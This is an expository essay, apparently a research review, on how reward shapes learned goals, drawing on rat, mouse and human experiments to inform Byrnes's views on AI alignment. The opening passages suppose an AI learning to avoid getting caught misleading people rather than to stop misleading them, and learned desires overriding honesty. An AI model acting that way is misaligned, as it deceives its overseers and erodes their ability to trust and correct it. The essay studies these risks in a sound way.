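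Stopping an AI's learning early doesn't guarantee a better goal. Byrnes doubts that an AI would first learn the simple thing its designers meant and only later pick up the loopholes. If an AI gets a bad reward whenever it annoys people by misleading them, it could learn either not to mislead them or not to get caught. He expects it to first learn not to get caught, because catching it is what directly annoys people.

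Stopping early also makes the result depend on the order of experience. In the café example, a learner frozen after five good lunches at one café keeps a strong liking for it and no interest in the other. If it had happened to cross the road on its first day, it would have the opposite preferences, though its reward function would be the same. If the AI kept updating forever, the designers could at least study the reward function to work out what would score highly. With an early stop, they would also need to know what the AI learned first.

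Byrnes thinks a worse problem is that an AI may extend its frozen desires to new cases in strange ways. Suppose engineers find the AI's concept of human flourishing, make it extremely attractive, and prevent any further change. The AI then has to decide whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith, which would promote some things we associate with flourishing and harm others. A person would think about it from several angles, and each would trigger innate social reactions. Byrnes fears that an AI without such reactions would have nothing comparable to guide it. It might choose almost at random, or replace the old concept with a new one it didn't care about.

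Several readers thought Byrnes underrated current language models, which already give sensible answers about unfamiliar moral cases. He attributes these answers mainly to the models' imitation of human writing, and expects reinforcement to matter more in later systems. But he also wrote that he might have been thinking about part of this problem in the wrong way.

Byrnes's two terms suggest that there may be a happy medium, but a commenter warned that there may not be. An AI could exploit flaws in one part of its reward while other desires, learned early and never corrected, generalize badly to new situations. Byrnes's examples point towards a selective approach, in which some desires keep changing and others, which he thinks include compassion, change only in suitable circumstances.

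Protected desires could still lose out to other desires in the same mind. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a later essay by Byrnes, lists as one possible failure that an AI's desires about the future will eventually squash virtues such as honesty. The commenter who doubted the happy medium had described how this might happen, using the example of a man whose quickest way to work goes through a passage that smells terrible. He dislikes the smell, but that gives him no reason to preserve the dislike, so he happily puts on a mask that filters the air. An AI that merely found lying unpleasant might deal with the unpleasantness in the same way.

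## What happens to learned wants when needs change or reward is triggered directly

Water tastes better after a long run than after a large meal, and seawater becomes pleasant to an animal that is short of sodium. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* uses the term alliesthesia for the way the body's needs change how rewarding something is. The change appears in the dopamine system as soon as the animal tastes the substance. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that a salty solution normally pushed the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level. After the rats lost sodium, the same taste produced larger peaks in dopamine activity than sugar did.

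The drives clearly control how rewarding salt is on the tongue, but they may not control the learned wants that guide an animal before it tastes the salt. If they control those wants too, an animal whose needs change should soon start working for different things. If reward trains a want but doesn't affect it afterwards, the animal should keep working for something it no longer needs.

### Making a reward less wanted

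Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind that did not depend on pressing. They then taught some of the rats an aversion to the lever's food, by making them ill after they ate it, and taught the others an aversion to the free food. In the final step, called the devaluation test, they let all the rats press the lever but delivered no food, so that the rats could not learn anything new about what pressing brings.

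The rats with an aversion to the food the lever delivered pressed less. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill and later tests confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong. If pressing had been only a tendency strengthened by past rewards, the aversion should not have reduced it. The rats seem to have represented the food that pressing produced, and their pressing depended on its current value to them, so they had a learned goal that was still under the control of reward.

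Long practice can remove this control. In 1982 Adams reported that rats pressed less after devaluation if they had earned 100 rewards in training, but not if they had earned 500. Psychologists usually say the overtrained rats have a habit, meaning that the sight of the lever triggers the press whatever the food is worth. O'Doherty and colleagues cite similar results from other rats, and a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues in which extended training also made people less sensitive to devaluation.

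The human result has been hard to repeat. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five experiments in which extra training failed to produce such habits in people. People may still have many habits, since a few days of pressing keys in a laboratory is little practice compared with twenty years of lighting a cigarette after coffee. But the failures make it risky to assume that repetition alone makes human wants independent of reward.

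A habit is also a poor example of a goal that persists after its reward is gone. Byrnes describes walking to a shelf for sweets so often that the walk itself acquires a positive valence, until he finds himself at the shelf without having thought of sweets. If he does this just after eating too many, his walking no longer depends on the reward, but that doesn't show he still wants sweets. An overtrained rat may likewise press a lever without having any outcome in mind.

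### Why some rats have to taste the food again

A rat with a good model of the world could work out that a lever isn't worth pressing once its food has become disgusting, but it may have to taste the food again to learn that it is disgusting. Adams and Dickinson's rats had that chance, because the food was paired with illness several times and they could eat it again after the first illness. When Bernard Balleine and Dickinson later used only one pairing, the rats kept pressing for sugar solution unless they had tasted it again before the test. The two researchers call this process incentive learning, in which an animal learns what an outcome is now worth by consuming it in its new state.

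*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) showed that the need to taste a reward again depends on how close an action is to that reward. Sixteen thirsty rats were trained to perform two actions in order. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and half did the reverse. After 15 sessions with water as the reward, the rats had a single session with a sugar solution. Eight rats were injected straight after this session with a substance that made them ill. The other eight received the injection six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar.

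The next day, with no reward available, the rats that had become ill straight after the sugar performed the second action less than the others did. The two groups performed the first action about equally often. In a second experiment, another 16 rats became ill straight after the sugar. Half of them then tasted sugar again, in a chamber without a lever or chain, and half tasted water. This time the rats that had tasted sugar again performed the first action less, while both groups performed the second action at an equally low rate.

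So on the same day, the same rat had one action that reflected the new value of sugar and another that still reflected the old one. The first was not a fixed habit, because about half an hour of occasional tastes of sugar was enough to reduce it. Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that night. The next morning he happily set off to find more watermelon, first felt sick when he saw the stalls, and gagged when he put a piece in his mouth.

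The same thing happens when a need changes without any illness. In the classic experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. When they were later tested thirsty but not hungry, they pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, although only the lever had brought anything to drink. Rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty, before they first saw the lever, pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain.

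Robert Rescorla got a different result. He trained rats to earn two different foods with two different actions, then made them ill once after one of the foods. They immediately did less of the action that had earned that food. Balleine and colleagues reply that Rescorla's rats could reach the food without pushing open a flap. In their own earlier studies, a flap had separated the lever from the food, and when they removed it, pressing also began to follow changes in hunger directly. The explanation is plausible, and the two-action experiments support it, though with only eight rats in each group.

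### The salt experiment

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes an experiment in which rats learned to dislike a lever. Whenever the lever slid out of the wall, with a sound, a tube squirted a 9% salt solution into the rat's mouth, about three times as salty as seawater. A different lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

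One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the researchers presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pushed it down over 1,000% more than on any previous day, even though none of them had yet tasted strong salt in the new state.

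The rats behaved as before towards the sugar lever and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more active. Later that day, when the researchers squirted the salt solution again, the rats showed about 40 times as many signs of pleasure, such as sticking out their tongues, as on any earlier day. Several days later, with their sodium back to normal, they partly lost their attraction to the salt lever, again without having tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

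This is the best evidence that a drive can keep control of a learned want. The rats had learned an arbitrary connection between lever and salt, yet a change in their bodies reversed their response to the lever before any new reward could teach them. The standard prediction-error rule can't produce this, because the lever's value would stay negative until the rats tasted salt and liked it. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, an essay he has since replaced, Byrnes argued more generally that no learner could do what the rats did if its only information about its reward function came from past rewards.

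He also mistakenly described the rats as carrying out a plan to get salt, and later corrected this. Nibbling the lever had never produced anything. The rats were attracted to something that signalled salt, and the experiment doesn't show that they would have carried out a sequence of actions to get salt.

The experiment has other limits. Judging by the statistics, the main test used only about a dozen rats. The researchers acknowledge that earlier experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find a lever attractive. Byrnes suspects that the rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt and eaten slightly salty food then, in which case salt deprivation was not completely new to them.

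That possibility is worth taking seriously because something similar happened with sugar water. When another team repeated the hunger-to-thirst experiment with a weaker solution, the rats adjusted to thirst at once. Dickinson and Balleine found the same, and suggested that the rats were drawing on past experience, because very weak sugar water tastes like the ordinary water they had drunk when thirsty all their lives.

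In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. In several regions, the lever combined with sodium deficiency produced much more Fos than deficiency alone. The largest increase, to 1,700% above the level in normal rats, was in the front half of the medial shell, an inner part of the nucleus accumbens. The paper's summary also lists the orbitofrontal cortex among the activated regions, but the increase there was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

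### Why the salt lever changed at once and the sugar lever didn't

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes explains both results with his learned predictors. One predicts valence, and many smaller ones predict bodily reactions such as salivation or nausea. He calls these smaller predictors' outputs visceral predictions.

When the salt lever appears, a visceral predictor signals that salt is about to arrive, whether or not the rat needs it. The hypothalamus and brainstem respond to this signal according to an innate rule that salt is good for an animal short of sodium. If the rat is short of sodium, they override the learned estimate with a positive valence, and the rat approaches the lever without any new learning.

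Byrnes proposes that visceral predictions reach only a few seconds or a few steps ahead of an outcome, while valence predictions reach much further. A rat standing at the sugar-water lever still has to press it, walk to the dispenser and push open a flap. It has learned that pressing is good, but it doesn't strongly predict that liquid is about to touch its tongue. The innate circuits detect that the rat is thirsty, and the cortex has learned that pressing brings sugar water, but the brain never combines the two pieces of information. The rat has to drink sugar water while thirsty before its valence predictor can learn that this is especially good.

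The same account fits Dickinson's morning in Sicily. The thought of watermelon from a distance still had a positive valence, and only seeing one up close triggered the prediction of nausea.

In a 1992 experiment by Balleine, rats pressed a lever for food and opened a flap to get it. Only opening the flap, the action closer to the food, followed the rats' current need, which supports the idea that an action's distance from the food matters. Rats that had learned to press while hungry kept pressing often when full, but seldom opened the flap. Rats that had learned while full pressed slowly when hungry, but often opened the flap.

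In 1983 Dickinson and a colleague found that sodium deficiency made rats press a lever more, but didn't direct them to the action that used to produce salt. For one group, the lever had given access to salt water while plain water became available by itself. For the other group, the two drinks were swapped. When deprived of salt, the rats immediately pressed more, even though they then had to walk to a drink, and both groups pressed equally often. The deficiency had made them more eager in a place where they had tasted salt. An experimenter who had tested only the first group would have concluded that the drive controlled a goal.

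Evidence from brain damage also suggests two processes. Balleine and colleagues describe a study in which damage to the shell of the nucleus accumbens stopped reward cues from boosting a rat's actions but left the rat sensitive to devaluation. Damage to the neighboring core removed sensitivity to devaluation but left the cues' effect intact. Byrnes places some of his visceral predictors in the shell, and Robinson and Berridge found their largest increase in activity there. That agreement is encouraging, though activity in the core also rose.

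Byrnes is not sure his explanation is right. Salt and sugar water might differ for reasons unrelated to delay, and he thinks experiments of this kind are an indirect way to learn how the brain works. In January 2026 he added that he had oversimplified. After Dickinson had gagged on the watermelon, even the thought of eating it in the distant future would probably have made him feel sick, so in people at least some visceral predictions must extend more than a few seconds ahead. A person can feel slightly sick at the thought of next month's banquet, so innate circuits have more chance to influence her goals and plans than a rat's.

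### A separate value for each need

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, offer a simpler mechanism. (This is the same Beren Millidge who thinks most human values come from culture.) They suppose that the brain keeps a separate learned value for each kind of reward, such as food, water and salt, and combines them according to what the body currently needs:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

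V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

Here rᵢ is the amount of reward of type i, Vᵢ is the learned value for that type, and mᵢ is how strongly the animal currently needs it. The first equation is the ordinary prediction error, calculated separately for each type.

Suppose a rat has learned that one lever predicts 1 unit of salt and another predicts 1 unit of sugar. While the rat has enough sodium, m is −1 for salt and 1 for sugar, so the salt lever is worth −1 and the sugar lever 1. If a drug makes the rat short of sodium and raises m for salt to 2, the salt lever is immediately worth 2, even though the learned predictions haven't changed. A standard learner would have stored only the salt lever's total value, −1, and would have to taste salt again to correct it.

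The model predicts that individual dopamine neurons should respond more to some kinds of reward than to others. Millidge and colleagues found only one published dataset that could test this with cues for distinct rewards, recorded from a monkey that saw pictures predicting juice or banana. Of 19 dopamine neurons, 7 responded in a way that depended on the type of reward as well as its value, and none of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data produced that many. Most of the neurons carried a mixture of signals for the two types. The result is preliminary, as the researchers say, because the data come from only one monkey.

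A rat experiment they simulated provides better evidence for control by current needs. The rats learned that one lever brought food and another brought sugar, then ate their fill of one. On the first trial afterwards, before the rats had earned any of that reward while full of it, they released less dopamine when its lever appeared than when the other did.

As it stands, though, the model predicts that a thirsty rat will prefer the sugar-water lever at once, because sugar water contains water. In the classic experiment, it did not. To help with this, the researchers add that the body's needs also affect learning, so the error used to update each value is mᵢδᵢ instead of δᵢ. A rat that meets the sugar-water lever while hungry but not thirsty has an m of about zero for water, so it learns nothing about the water the lever provides. When the rat later becomes thirsty, the lever's value for water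 is still zero.

The refinement still can't explain why drinking sugar water while thirsty beforehand helped. Those rats also learned about the lever only while hungry, so the lever's own value for water should have stayed at zero. To benefit from the earlier drinking, a rat has to connect the lever with sugar water and sugar water with relief from thirst, which requires something more like a world-model. The salt rats had also learned that their lever predicted salt when they didn't need salt, so lacking a need can't always prevent learning.

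Reward bases therefore work best for cues that come just before a basic reward. The model also requires a list of needs, and Millidge and colleagues assume that the brain has an innate channel for salt. That assumption is reasonable because an animal can die without salt, but it is harder to see what channel would let a bodily need raise or lower a woman's wish for free elections.

### Pressing a lever for the current itself

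Researchers can test the power of reward more directly by triggering it without food or drink. Stimulating particular neurons in the hypothalamus makes an animal drink within seconds, even when it has had all the water it needs. The animal's behavior also depends on what is available. In one old experiment, rats ate when a current reached the hypothalamus. When the experimenters replaced the food with a water spout, the rats began drinking after a few days, and they often kept drinking when the food returned. The rats' experience in between had changed which want the same stimulation supported.

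In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, reported an experiment in which 15 rats could press a lever to send a brief current through electrodes implanted in their brains. The results depended on where the electrodes were. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region deep in the front half of the brain, spent most of their time pressing, and one pressed more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. When Olds and Milner switched the current off, the rats soon stopped pressing.

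That quick stop suggests that pressing depended closely on the current. This fits the other experiments, because the current arrived at the moment of the press, with no walk or flap in between. Food removes hunger, but the current met no need, so there was no obvious point at which the rat would have had enough.

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, gave a few patients similar control over electrodes in their own brains. In 1963 he described a young man with epilepsy who could choose between several buttons. The septal button made him feel good, as if he were building up to an orgasm. But he most often pressed another button, which irritated him. It made him feel that he was about to recall a memory, and he kept trying to bring it into focus. How often he pressed a button was therefore not a reliable measure of how pleasant he said it felt.

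In 1972 Heath and Charles Moan described another patient, who stimulated his own brain more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when they disconnected him. They were trying to use the stimulation to make a gay man attracted to women, and they arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute. It is very doubtful that a psychiatric patient in his position could refuse freely or describe his feelings without being influenced by what his doctors hoped to hear. Heath's patients were also few and seriously ill, and Heath was in effect judging the success of his own treatment.

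In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a different sort of case, a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. The current also produced erotic sensations. She came to stimulate herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back.

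The researchers were not trying to produce this effect, which makes the case somewhat more trustworthy than Heath's, but it is still one patient with severe pain. Her behaviour suggests that directly triggered reward can create an extremely strong want in an adult with established goals. But she evidently still had some of those goals, or she would have had no reason to ask her family for help.

### Wanting the current before feeling it

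Rats and people in these cases sought the stimulation only after they had felt it. When a rat did not start pressing the lever by itself, Olds and Milner put it on the lever every few minutes. Before feeling the current, no rat behaved as if it had a general goal of obtaining reward and was looking for new ways to achieve it. This fits Turner's view that reward changes the learner, since the current strengthened whatever the rat had been doing when the stimulation came.

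But a rat can't know what the lever does until it presses it. Its initial lack of interest may be due to ignorance, since a perfect reward-seeker with the same information would behave the same way. To tell ignorance from a real lack of interest, we need a learner that understands what the current would do but has never felt it. People can be in that position. Most people who read about Heath's septal button don't try to get one, but brain surgery is dangerous enough to deter a reward-seeker too. A person who turns down a drug because she foresees what it would do to her is a clearer case, since taking it would be easy.

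It's also unclear what experience teaches the subject to want. A rat that presses a lever 7,500 times may want the sensation, or it may find the lever irresistible without representing any sensation. The woman with the thalamic electrode could say what she was after, but it's not obvious that she wanted pleasure.

### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge, one of the two researchers who ran the salt experiment, has argued for decades that wanting a reward and liking it are separate processes in the brain. By wanting he means the pull of a reward or its cue, and by liking he means the pleasure of getting the reward. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) proposed that dopamine makes rewards attractive. They concluded from a review and a new study of dopamine depletion that it provides neither the pleasure nor the learning.

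His later work keeps the distinction between wanting and liking. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson write that large and robust systems that include dopamine generate wanting, while liking depends on smaller and more fragile systems that don't need dopamine. They argue that in addiction, repeated drug use makes the wanting system excessively responsive. A smoker may then crave cigarettes more each year without enjoying them more.

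*Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) treats learning as a third component of reward, alongside liking and wanting. The 1998 claim that dopamine plays no part in learning now looks too strong. In the mouse experiment by Campbell and colleagues, dopamine stimulation without food or water was enough to give an odour a learned value. Dopamine could both train a value and affect how strongly that value motivates the animal at a given moment. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* proposes a way to calculate this momentary effect, and draws on experiments in which amphetamine, which stimulates dopamine release, changed how strongly a cue for sugar motivated the animals.

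In the salt experiment, wanting and liking changed together. Over 80% of the rats showed signs of pleasure at the lever itself, towards the end of its presentation. If one can also occur without the other, then the claim that people want reward has at least two meanings. It could mean that they pursue pleasure, or that they feel drawn to whatever has engaged the dopamine system, with or without pleasure. Turner's pizza example, in which people prefer the pleasure of eating to the eating itself, concerns only the first meaning. Heath's epileptic patient pressed an irritating button because he wanted to recover a memory, which doesn't obviously fit either meaning.

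The distinction also weakens the inference from compulsion to goals. A smoker who has just failed to quit for the fifth time is strongly controlled by something his reward system once learned, but that doesn't mean he values smoking. He may smoke even though he sincerely wants to stop and gets no pleasure from the cigarette.

### How closely a want follows the drives

The animal experiments differ mostly in how far the behaviour is from the reward and how much practice the animal has had.

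| Behaviour | What changed | What the animal did before tasting the reward again |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching a lever that comes just before salt | Sodium deficiency | Approached at first sight |
| The last action before sugar | Illness after sugar | Did less of it |
| An earlier action in the same sequence | Illness after sugar | Carried on as before |
| Pressing a sugar-water lever learned while hungry | Thirst instead of hunger | Did not come to favour it |
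| Pressing a lever after long training | Aversion to the food | Often carried on |

Most of the goals that people argue about are only distantly connected to any basic reward. A woman trains as a surgeon partly because her father admires surgeons, and he dies in her second year. If she resembles the rats, her wish to be a surgeon won't change as soon as he dies. It may change when she is next in an operating theatre and finds the work less rewarding than before. Unlike a rat, she could also imagine the operating theatre in detail beforehand, and perhaps learn from that.

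Some outcomes can't be experienced again in this way. A man who works for thirty years towards a seat in parliament can't find out what the seat is worth to him until he wins it. His want might persist just because he never gets the evidence that would correct it. His goal might then seem to have become independent of reward, when he was relying on an old estimate of the seat's value.

If a goal were truly independent of reward, its owner would go on wanting the outcome even after getting it and finding it unrewarding. Balleine's rats gave up the earlier action soon after tasting the sugar. The overtrained rats are not clear examples of an independent goal either, because they may have had no outcome in mind. But all these animals were working for food, drink or salt, which matter to a rat because of what they do for its body. A father's wish for his daughter to recover may work differently,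 and no one has found an ethical way to test such a wish by devaluing its outcome.

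## Whether the cortex learns its goals from anything besides subcortical reward

Reward may also not have been the only signal that changed connections in the father's brain. If the cortex learns from several such signals, reward can't fix its goals alone. But a signal supplies goals only if it changes what a person wants, and some of the candidates change only what she knows or does. Defenders of the drives can also reply that evolution built the other signals too, whatever they are.

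### Learning to predict

Much of the cortex seems to learn by predicting the next sensory input. If an infant expects a ball to roll out from behind a sofa and it doesn't, the prediction error can improve her model of the room whether or not she wanted the ball.

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes explains why evolution would keep some of the brain's learning separate from reward. He imagines a deity who redesigns the brain of a man called Ned so that whenever something very bad happens, every part of the brain changes to make it less likely in similar situations. Ned goes camping, wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. The rule makes camping there less appealing, as the deity intended. It also makes Ned less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and makes his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.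 All three changes reduce how often Ned sees a spider coming, but only the first keeps him away from spiders.

Byrnes calls this failure wishful thinking. He thinks the brain avoids it by training its early sensory areas purely by prediction and giving some higher visual areas a separate reward for noticing important things, whether good or bad. He also thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem don't learn, because circuits that both calculate a reward and learn to increase it would soon stop measuring anything useful.

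Ned's case is an argument about good design, and doesn't prove that the brain fully separates the two kinds of learning. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, doubt that a mind first describes the world and then evaluates it. They borrow from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group things under one concept because they serve the same purpose. A woman who only wants to reach the park can treat every route as the same. If she also wants coffee on the way, she has to distinguish routes that pass a café from those that don't.

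This theory is about which distinctions people draw, and it is compatible with Byrnes's point. Fear of spiders could make Ned better at telling spiders from beetles without making him mistake spiders for beetles. But if Amir and colleagues are right, reward can influence the world-model indirectly, through the goals it helped train.

Prediction contributes to the content of goals by limiting what a person can want. A woman can't want to be free of debt until her cortex has learned what debt is, and someone with identical drives who grew up in a society without money would never have that goal. But prediction doesn't obviously make her dislike debt. Even Millidge, who traces most human values to culture and language, relies on something like praise to make a learned concept attractive.

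Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014), in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, develop in detail the reply that innate circuits are behind all this. In their model of the brain, reflexes serve the body's needs, and a second layer learns about the surroundings and assigns good or bad values to what it learns. A third layer holds recent perceptions and actions in short-term memory. When the agent reaches a reward or punishment, this layer moves the whole sequence into long-term memory, labelled with the goal it led to and whether the result was good. Innate values therefore affect which experiences the agent can later use in planning. They think even the goal of becoming an expert on Byzantine culture is "bootstrapped" from bodily needs.

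If they are right, the scholar's goal and her hunger have a common origin. The goal still differs in content, because it is about Byzantium rather than the body's need for nutrients.

Byrnes's essay takes its title from *Reward Is Enough*, a paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. Byrnes thinks they might call a brain with several teachers just a more sophisticated reinforcement learner. They could define the term that way, but then calling the brain a reinforcement learner would no longer imply that reward determines what it learns.

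Even the reward from innate circuits may not be a single quantity that drives all of an animal's learning. Byrnes points out that a young songbird has to choose both how to sing and how much time to spend practising. If better singing always brought more reward, a bad singer would find practice unrewarding just when it most needed to practise. He says that evolution solved this by sending different signals to different parts of the brain. One part gets more reward when the song sounds better, while the other gets more reward for practising when the song sounds worse.

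### Goals that act as rewards

A person can decide that almost anything counts as success. Someone doing a crossword is pleased when a word fits, though no innate circuit responds to crosswords. *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) investigated whether the brain treats such successes as rewards.

In one study, participants learned by trial and error which responses were correct. The feedback was points in one condition and one of two unfamiliar fractals (intricate abstract patterns) in the other. In the fractal condition, participants knew which image was the goal, and the goal changed on every trial. They still learned from the images, though less efficiently than from points, and brain scans showed reward-like responses in dopamine circuits. Stronger activity in the prefrontal cortex while participants took in the goal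 was associated with more reliable reward signals afterwards.

The learning rule can stay the same as before if the reward is

r = 1 when o = g, and r = 0 otherwise.

Here o is the outcome that appears and g is the goal the person has in mind. An experimenter can change g, and therefore r, with one instruction, whereas r in the salt experiment depended on an innate response to salt.

In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems for goal achievement*, Molinaro and Collins repeated the behavioural part with a different task. University students learned which of three keys to press for each of six pictures, such as vegetables or cartoon characters. A correct press produced either a "+1" or the goal fractal.

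| Goal images | Participants analysed | Accuracy with points | Accuracy with goal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New on every trial | 90 | 79% | 65% |
| The same throughout | 93 | 79% | 76% |

Guessing would give about 33%, so the students learned well from an image that meant nothing to them outside the experiment. They rarely made mistakes when pressing a separate key to "collect" each success, so failing to recognise the goal explains little of the gap. Much of the gap came from the effort of remembering a new goal each time, since it shrank when the images stayed the same. Some of it may have come from students wanting the images less, since they said points felt more rewarding. But when one image remained the goal throughout the experiment, they gradually came to like it more than the other image.

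*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) suggests how a temporary goal of this kind could last. At first, people have to hold the goal in working memory and compare each outcome with it. After enough repetition, they store a simplified description with only the features they need to recognise success, which frees working memory. For example, a man who has spent a year trying to run a marathon in four hours may no longer need to remind himself why a fast kilometre is good. In support of this account, the paper reports that people learned less accurately when they had more possible goals to keep track of.

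Some earlier evidence that the brain tracks reward may also have been evidence that it tracks goals. In most experiments on choice, people try to pick the best option, so the most rewarding option is also the one that fits the task. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) sometimes asked people to pick the worst option instead. How well the options fit the task then explained choices and brain activity better than expected reward did, although they also found separate signals of expected reward.

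Someone who thinks the drives fix the cortex's goals can argue that they also explain why the students in Molinaro and Collins's experiment pursued a fractal. The students received course credit, and most of them probably wanted to do what the experimenters asked. They would surely have stopped pursuing the goal image if the experimenters had announced that it no longer counted. The image was a means to something else they wanted, and that want may well have begun with a drive for approval. The reward-like responses also occurred in evolved dopamine circuits.

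This reply is convincing about where the goal comes from, but it doesn't show that the goal and the drive have the same content, because no innate circuit prefers one new fractal to another. The experiments also leave unclear how strongly the drives control the goal. The points used for comparison are themselves a learned reward, and nobody had to choose between a fractal and food when hungry. According to Molinaro and Collins, the result from McDougle's team was also weaker in the dorsomedial striatum, where prediction errors after goal images did not reach statistical significance, though comparisons across the whole brain found no difference between images and points.

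The drives may have more influence before a person commits to a goal than afterwards. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that people weigh costs and benefits carefully while choosing a goal, but that once they commit to it, they mainly value progress towards it. If so, comfort might matter a lot to the marathon runner when he decides whether to enter the race, and much less at the thirtieth kilometre.

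### A second learner in the frontal cortex

In 2016, Wang and colleagues built artificial networks that could learn which of two new options gave more reward, even after the researchers had frozen the networks' connections. In 2018, they proposed that the prefrontal cortex works in a similar way. In their account, dopamine slowly adjusts the connections in the prefrontal cortex over many tasks, until activity there can keep a running record of recent choices and rewards. That activity then works as a second, faster reinforcement learner, guiding the next choice within seconds without further changes to the connections.

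Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested the idea in mice. On each trial, a mouse chose to lick a left or a right spout. One spout might have a 60% chance of being loaded with water and the other 10%, and the better side changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks of training, the mice got better at using recent rewards to choose a side.

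The researchers used light to block a molecule that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex need to strengthen their connections, after every choice for 30 sessions. The five treated mice learned more slowly than five controls. The same treatment had no detectable effect in another five mice that were already experts, but experts still needed the region's activity. When the researchers briefly silenced it in six expert mice, on about 13% of trials, the animals' next choice hardly depended on recent rewards, and they fell back on whichever side they favoured.

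These results fit the proposal well. Changes in connections helped the mice learn how to learn, and the fast learning then happened through activity. However, the groups were small, and the treatment blocked only one kind of change in connections. The conclusion about rats in the title of *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) is hard to reconcile with the silencing result, in which the effect appeared in the next choice. *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex for generalizing the structure* reports that mice made fewer out-of-order moves as they went from one reversal problem to the next. This is further evidence that mice learn how to learn, but it doesn't show that the cortex runs its own reinforcement learning.

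The fast learner is a second teacher, but it had no independent goal in these experiments. Dopamine had helped to build it, and it closely followed water, its only reward. This is therefore the strongest case for the reply about common origin. We can't tell whether the two learners would pursue different goals, because the task offered only water.

The experiment does show that a reward can leave a policy unsettled for a long time. A loaded spout stayed loaded until the mouse licked it. If a spout has a 10% chance of being loaded on each trial, the chance that it holds water n trials after a mouse last emptied it is

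1 − 0.9ⁿ

After nine trials without a visit, the poor spout has a 61% chance of holding water, slightly better than the 60% chance at the good spout, which the mouse has been emptying every time. To get the most water, a learner would therefore check the poor side now and then. Hattori and colleagues trained artificial networks on the task, and these learned to switch sides in a way that exploited the rule, but the mice did not, at least in the time they had.

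### Dopamine that carries no value

Unlike the dopamine signals discussed so far, which concern reward, dopamine in the tail of the striatum, at its back end, seems to respond to how surprising an action is. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) studied this signal in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*. Mice heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones, which indicated whether to go to the left or right port for water. At first, dopamine in this region rose strongly when a mouse moved towards the port opposite the recorded side of the brain. The response shrank as the mouse learned which way to go, and grew again when white noise replaced the familiar sound. Giving the mouse more or less water than it expected made no significant difference to the response.

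The researchers call this signal an action prediction error. A simple version of the rule is

h ← h + α(1 − h)

where h is how strongly a sound predicts going left, and the update happens whenever the mouse does go left. If h begins at 0.5 and α is 0.2, three such choices raise it to 0.6, 0.68 and 0.74, while the error shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4 to 0.32. Reward appears nowhere in the rule, so the habit can go on growing after the water stops, provided that the mouse keeps going left.

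To test whether the signal drives learning, the team used light to release dopamine in this region while mice were choosing. The mice gradually became more likely to repeat the choice when they heard the same kind of sound. Releasing dopamine at the time of the outcome had no such effect, and the mice didn't come to seek or avoid places where they received the stimulation. After the dopamine neurons serving this region were destroyed in nine mice, those mice learned more slowly than five controls and reached a lower level of performance.

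Action prediction errors alone can't start the learning. In the team's computer model, a learner with only these errors kept choosing at random, because it had only random choices to repeat. When a reward-based learner ran alongside it, the pair learned faster than the reward-based learner alone. The mice showed a similar shift from reward-based learning to learning from action prediction errors. Silencing the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, and the effect became consistent only after the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

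Greenstreet and colleagues themselves trace the habits in this system to reward. They write that the habits form when an animal repeats actions it first took in pursuit of value, so the habits in effect store what the animal once learned from reward. This common origin doesn't give the habits the same content as the reward, because a habit of turning left at a high tone doesn't represent water or any other outcome. For the same reason, this teaching signal doesn't provide a new source of goals.

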